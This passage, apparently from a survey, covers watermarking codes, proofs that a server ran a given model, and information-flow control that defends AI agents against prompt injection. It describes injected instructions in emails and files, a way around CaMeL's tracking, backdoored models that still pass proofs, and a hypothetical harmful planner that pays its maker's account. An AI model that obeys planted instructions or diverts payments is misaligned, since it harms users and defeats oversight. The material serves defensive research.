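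The first codes tolerated a fixed share of random substitutions and deletions. Golowich and Moitra (2024) extended this to insertions, deletions and substitutions that an adversary chooses, but their code uses a large alphabet, so the text must contain more randomness. A 2025 code uses bits instead, but it relies on a less standard assumption and has no version in which the key for marking text is public.

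Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *High-Rate Public-Key Pseudorandom Codes for Edit Errors*, constructed the first public-key code over bits that tolerates adversarial edits. Their reduction starts from a code that corrects substitutions and applies a random mapping that turns k edits into on the order of k² substitutions. They assume either that learning parity with noise is hard even for fairly slow algorithms, or that it and a related problem are hard for efficient ones. For a codeword of n bits, the code tolerates a 1/n^γ share of edits, for any fixed positive γ, so the tolerated share shrinks as the codeword grows.

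These theorems measure changes to a text by counting edits, and no theorem guarantees that the mark survives a paraphrase that keeps the meaning but changes most of the words. Robustness also helps forgers, who can alter a few words of a marked text so that the model appears to have written something offensive. *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* (2026) addresses this problem. Earlier marks that were both undetectable and unforgeable did not withstand editing.

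### Proving which model ran

A company that sells access to a large model could save money by secretly running a smaller one. *SafetyNets* (Ghodsi, Gu and Garg, 2017) shows how a server can prove to a client that it ran the right network. The proof system is sound, which means that the client rejects any answer other than what the stated network computes from the stated input, with probability very close to 1, whatever the server does.

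The core of the method is the sum-check protocol. Each number in a layer's output is a sum of products of weights and inputs, and the server's claim about it can be rewritten as a claim about a polynomial g with n variables, modulo a large prime p. The server claims that the values of g add up to y over all 2ⁿ ways of setting the variables to 0 or 1. The client checks the claim without doing the addition:

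1. The server sends a polynomial h in one variable, which should equal the sum over every variable except the first.
2. The client checks that h(0) + h(1) = y, then picks a random number q and replaces the first variable with it. The new claim is that the remaining sum equals h(q).
3. They repeat this for the other variables, until the client has to evaluate g at only one point.

If y is wrong, the server has to send a false h, because the two values of the correct h would add up to the correct total instead of y. Two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points, so the next claim is almost certainly false as well. A wrong y goes undetected with probability at most nd/p. For 20 variables, degree 3 and a prime near 2⁶¹, this bound is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁷. The protocol works backwards through the network, turning a claim about each layer's output into one about its input, until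 only the weights and the original input remain for the client to check.

This proof does not assume that any problem is hard to solve, and the guarantee holds even against a server with unlimited computing power. Ghodsi and colleagues tested it on networks with three and four layers, where it added less than 5 per cent to the server's work. But the client had to know the weights and take part in every round, and the hidden layers had to square their inputs because the protocol could not handle ReLU.

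### Where the random oracle comes in

Companies usually want to keep their weights secret. The server can instead publish a commitment, a short string that fixes the weights without revealing them, and prove that the committed model produced the answer. To avoid exchanging messages with every client during the proof, it uses the Fiat-Shamir transform, and the usual security proof treats the transform's hash function as a random oracle. The proof system handles the network as an ordinary list of arithmetic operations, so the network is not idealised.

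*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) reports a soundness error of 2⁻¹⁰³ in the random oracle model for a system that proves every token of a language model's response. This figure includes the effect of a small computational puzzle that makes each cheating attempt take more computation. A cheating server that computes 2⁶⁰ hashes succeeds with probability at most roughly 2⁻⁴³. The 2025 attack on Fiat-Shamir showed that such a bound can fail when the attacker chooses the program, so it matters who chooses the model and when. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) fixes the weights at publication, before any proof's challenges exist.

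The main obstacle has been the computing time needed to produce a proof. According to *Jolt Atlas* (2026), general-purpose proof systems take 100,000 to 1,000,000 times as long as the computation they prove. Systems designed for neural networks are much faster. *zkComposer* (2026) measured 147.7 seconds for one of them, zkGPT, to prove 64 tokens that took 0.095 seconds to generate, a factor of about 1,600. In November 2026, Solberg reported a factor of 41 to 50 on a single graphics processor, at a cost of 6.4 cents for a request of 4,096 tokens. Checking a proof took 19 to 56 seconds on one processor core.

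Two months earlier, *Beyond Training* (2026) had found that none of the four vendors it examined offered such proofs, and had described the overhead as orders of magnitude too high to be commercially viable. A factor of 41 is still too much for most chat services, but it may be acceptable for an occasional loan decision or medical report.

Methods that need less computation give up part of the guarantee. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) proves only a random selection of layers, and has done this once for a model with 70 billion parameters, Llama-2-70B. If the server proves eight of that model's 80 layers, a falsified layer has a 90 per cent chance of going undetected. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) opens only the values along some paths through the network. The server commits to a whole run in 5.8 milliseconds, whereas the system zkLLM takes 388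 seconds to prove a run of a model with 7 billion parameters. But the guarantee then depends again on an unproved assumption about trained networks, that a different model would leave distinguishable values along such paths.

### A correct run of a bad model

Ghodsi and colleagues state in a footnote that their method cannot catch the model's own mistakes. If a harmful prompt gets past a model's safeguards, the server can give a valid proof that the model produced the harmful answer. A model with a backdoor also passes, since the proof shows that the server used the committed weights, not how they were chosen.

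The proof is still useful for safety. If an outside evaluator tests the committed model, the proof lets users check later that they are getting the same one. Without it, the company could submit a safer model for testing and run a cheaper one for its customers. Even with the proof, a company that chooses its own random numbers can generate many responses, pick the one it prefers and prove that the model produced it. The system can prevent this by fixing the random numbers in advance.

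### Rules about data and actions

An AI agent reads emails, files and web pages and calls tools that send messages or move money. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker hides an instruction in that material, such as an order to forward the user's mail to a stranger. Developers can train a model to ignore such orders, but attackers keep finding new wordings that work.

In information-flow control, software outside the model labels every piece of data with whether it comes from a trusted source and who may read it. Anything computed from several pieces gets the strictest combination of their labels. A fixed program checks the labels before each tool call and doesn't try to recognise the attack. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, Microsoft's design for such an agent, which uses two basic rules. A consequential action may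 depend only on trusted data, and a message may contain only data that all its recipients are allowed to read.

Under these rules, an agent that reads one email from a stranger can do very little afterwards, because everything it produces counts as untrusted. FIDES therefore stores untrusted text in variables that the planning model can pass to tools but not read. Suppose the user asks the agent to check three emails and add any requested meeting to the calendar. A second model, which cannot call tools, reads the emails and answers only yes or no to whether they request a meeting. The planner uses this answer to decide whether to call the calendar tool. The second model then extracts the date and names into another variable, which goes straight to the calendar tool. An attacker can cause a false meeting to be added, but cannot make the planner send an email instead.

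CaMeL (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) also separates the two models. Its planner writes a program before seeing any untrusted data, and an interpreter runs the program and tracks the labels.

### What exactly is guaranteed

Costa and colleagues show that their label tracking can enforce explicit secrecy, which means that secret data never flows directly into anything an outsider can observe. An outsider may still learn a little from which tools the agent calls. Noninterference is a stronger property that requires what an outsider sees not to depend on the secret at all, but Costa and colleagues considered it too restrictive for a practical agent.

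CaMeL has no comparable theorem, and *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) shows ways around its tracking. In one, a program sets a variable "rich" to true, then changes it to false if the user's bank balance is low. CaMeL marks the variable as secret only if the change happens. If the balance is high, the variable stays public, and the program can send an email that depends on it. The recipient then knows that the balance is high.

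Garby and colleagues designed a small programming language for agents and proved noninterference for every program in it, including programs that a language model writes while the agent runs. They compare each program with an imaginary version that stops any computation as soon as it involves a secret and inserts a dummy value. The imaginary version behaves the same whatever the secrets are, and it produces every visible result at least as often as the real program does. The same upper limits on the probabilities of visible results therefore apply to the real program whatever the secrets are, and changing the secrets can make a visible difference only by changing how often the program fails to finish. The proof has been verified with the proof checker Lean. It does not assume that any problem is hard to solve, and it holds against attackers with unlimited computing power.

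### Attacks stopped and tasks lost

Both groups used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents carry out simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks while attackers plant instructions in the data. Using GPT-4o, Costa and colleagues counted 152 successful attacks on a basic agent without rules and 21 on FIDES without its rules. With the rules switched on, no real attack succeeded against either agent. This is partly because the researchers marked as untrusted every type of data that the benchmark's attacks use. In a real system, someone has to assign these labels without knowing where attacks will come from.

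The rules also block legitimate work. The table shows the share of banking tasks that agents completed when nobody attacked them.

| Agent and model | Without the rules | With the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Basic agent, GPT-4o | 98.8% | 37.5% |
| FIDES, GPT-4o | 65.0% | 52.5% |
| CaMeL, GPT-5.2 | 66.7% | 37.5% |
| Randori, GPT-5.2 | not tested | 75.0% |

Garby and colleagues supplied the figures for CaMeL and for Randori, their own agent. With only 16 banking tasks, the margins of error for both agents are around 20 percentage points or more. Randori avoids much of the loss because its planner, before reading any untrusted data, may declare particular pieces of it trustworthy. This weakens the protection against false instructions, but the theorem about secrets still holds.

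Across three models, Randori resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. In both failures, the user had asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced its contents. CaMeL's developers had encountered the same case and excluded it from their threat model. The original and altered files have the same label, so a rule about sources must either forbid all payments based on files or allow the attacker's payment too.

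The rules also allow other harms. An email can make the second model write an empty or misleading summary, which the agent then delivers to the user. In one banking test, FIDES had to change the user's password if it found a suspicious transaction. It changed the password based on the amount alone, without reading the descriptions. The rules allowed this because the amount came from a trusted source.

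### The same theorem for a harmful model

Suppose a developer replaces the model in each design with one trained to do harm. The watermark remains undetectable, and the server can still prove that it ran the model correctly. The label checks still protect the agent's secrets, as long as the tools carry the right checks and labels. These theorems hold for harmful models because their proofs don't assume that the model behaves well. The generator-and-judge theorem, by contrast, assumes that one of its models reliably recognises harm.

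A proof that leaves the model out also has the security parameter that a proof about the model lacks. A designer can make a watermark harder to notice by using a longer key, or strengthen a proof of computation by adding more checks, without retraining the model. But a longer key doesn't change what the text says.

Information-flow control comes closest to a safety property because it limits what the agent does, but its labels only record where data came from, not whether the model misused it. Suppose the user asks the agent to pay the rent, and a harmful planner enters its maker's account number. The rule about trusted sources permits the payment because no untrusted data influenced it. A list of approved accounts would stop this payment, but most harms are harder for a program to recognise.
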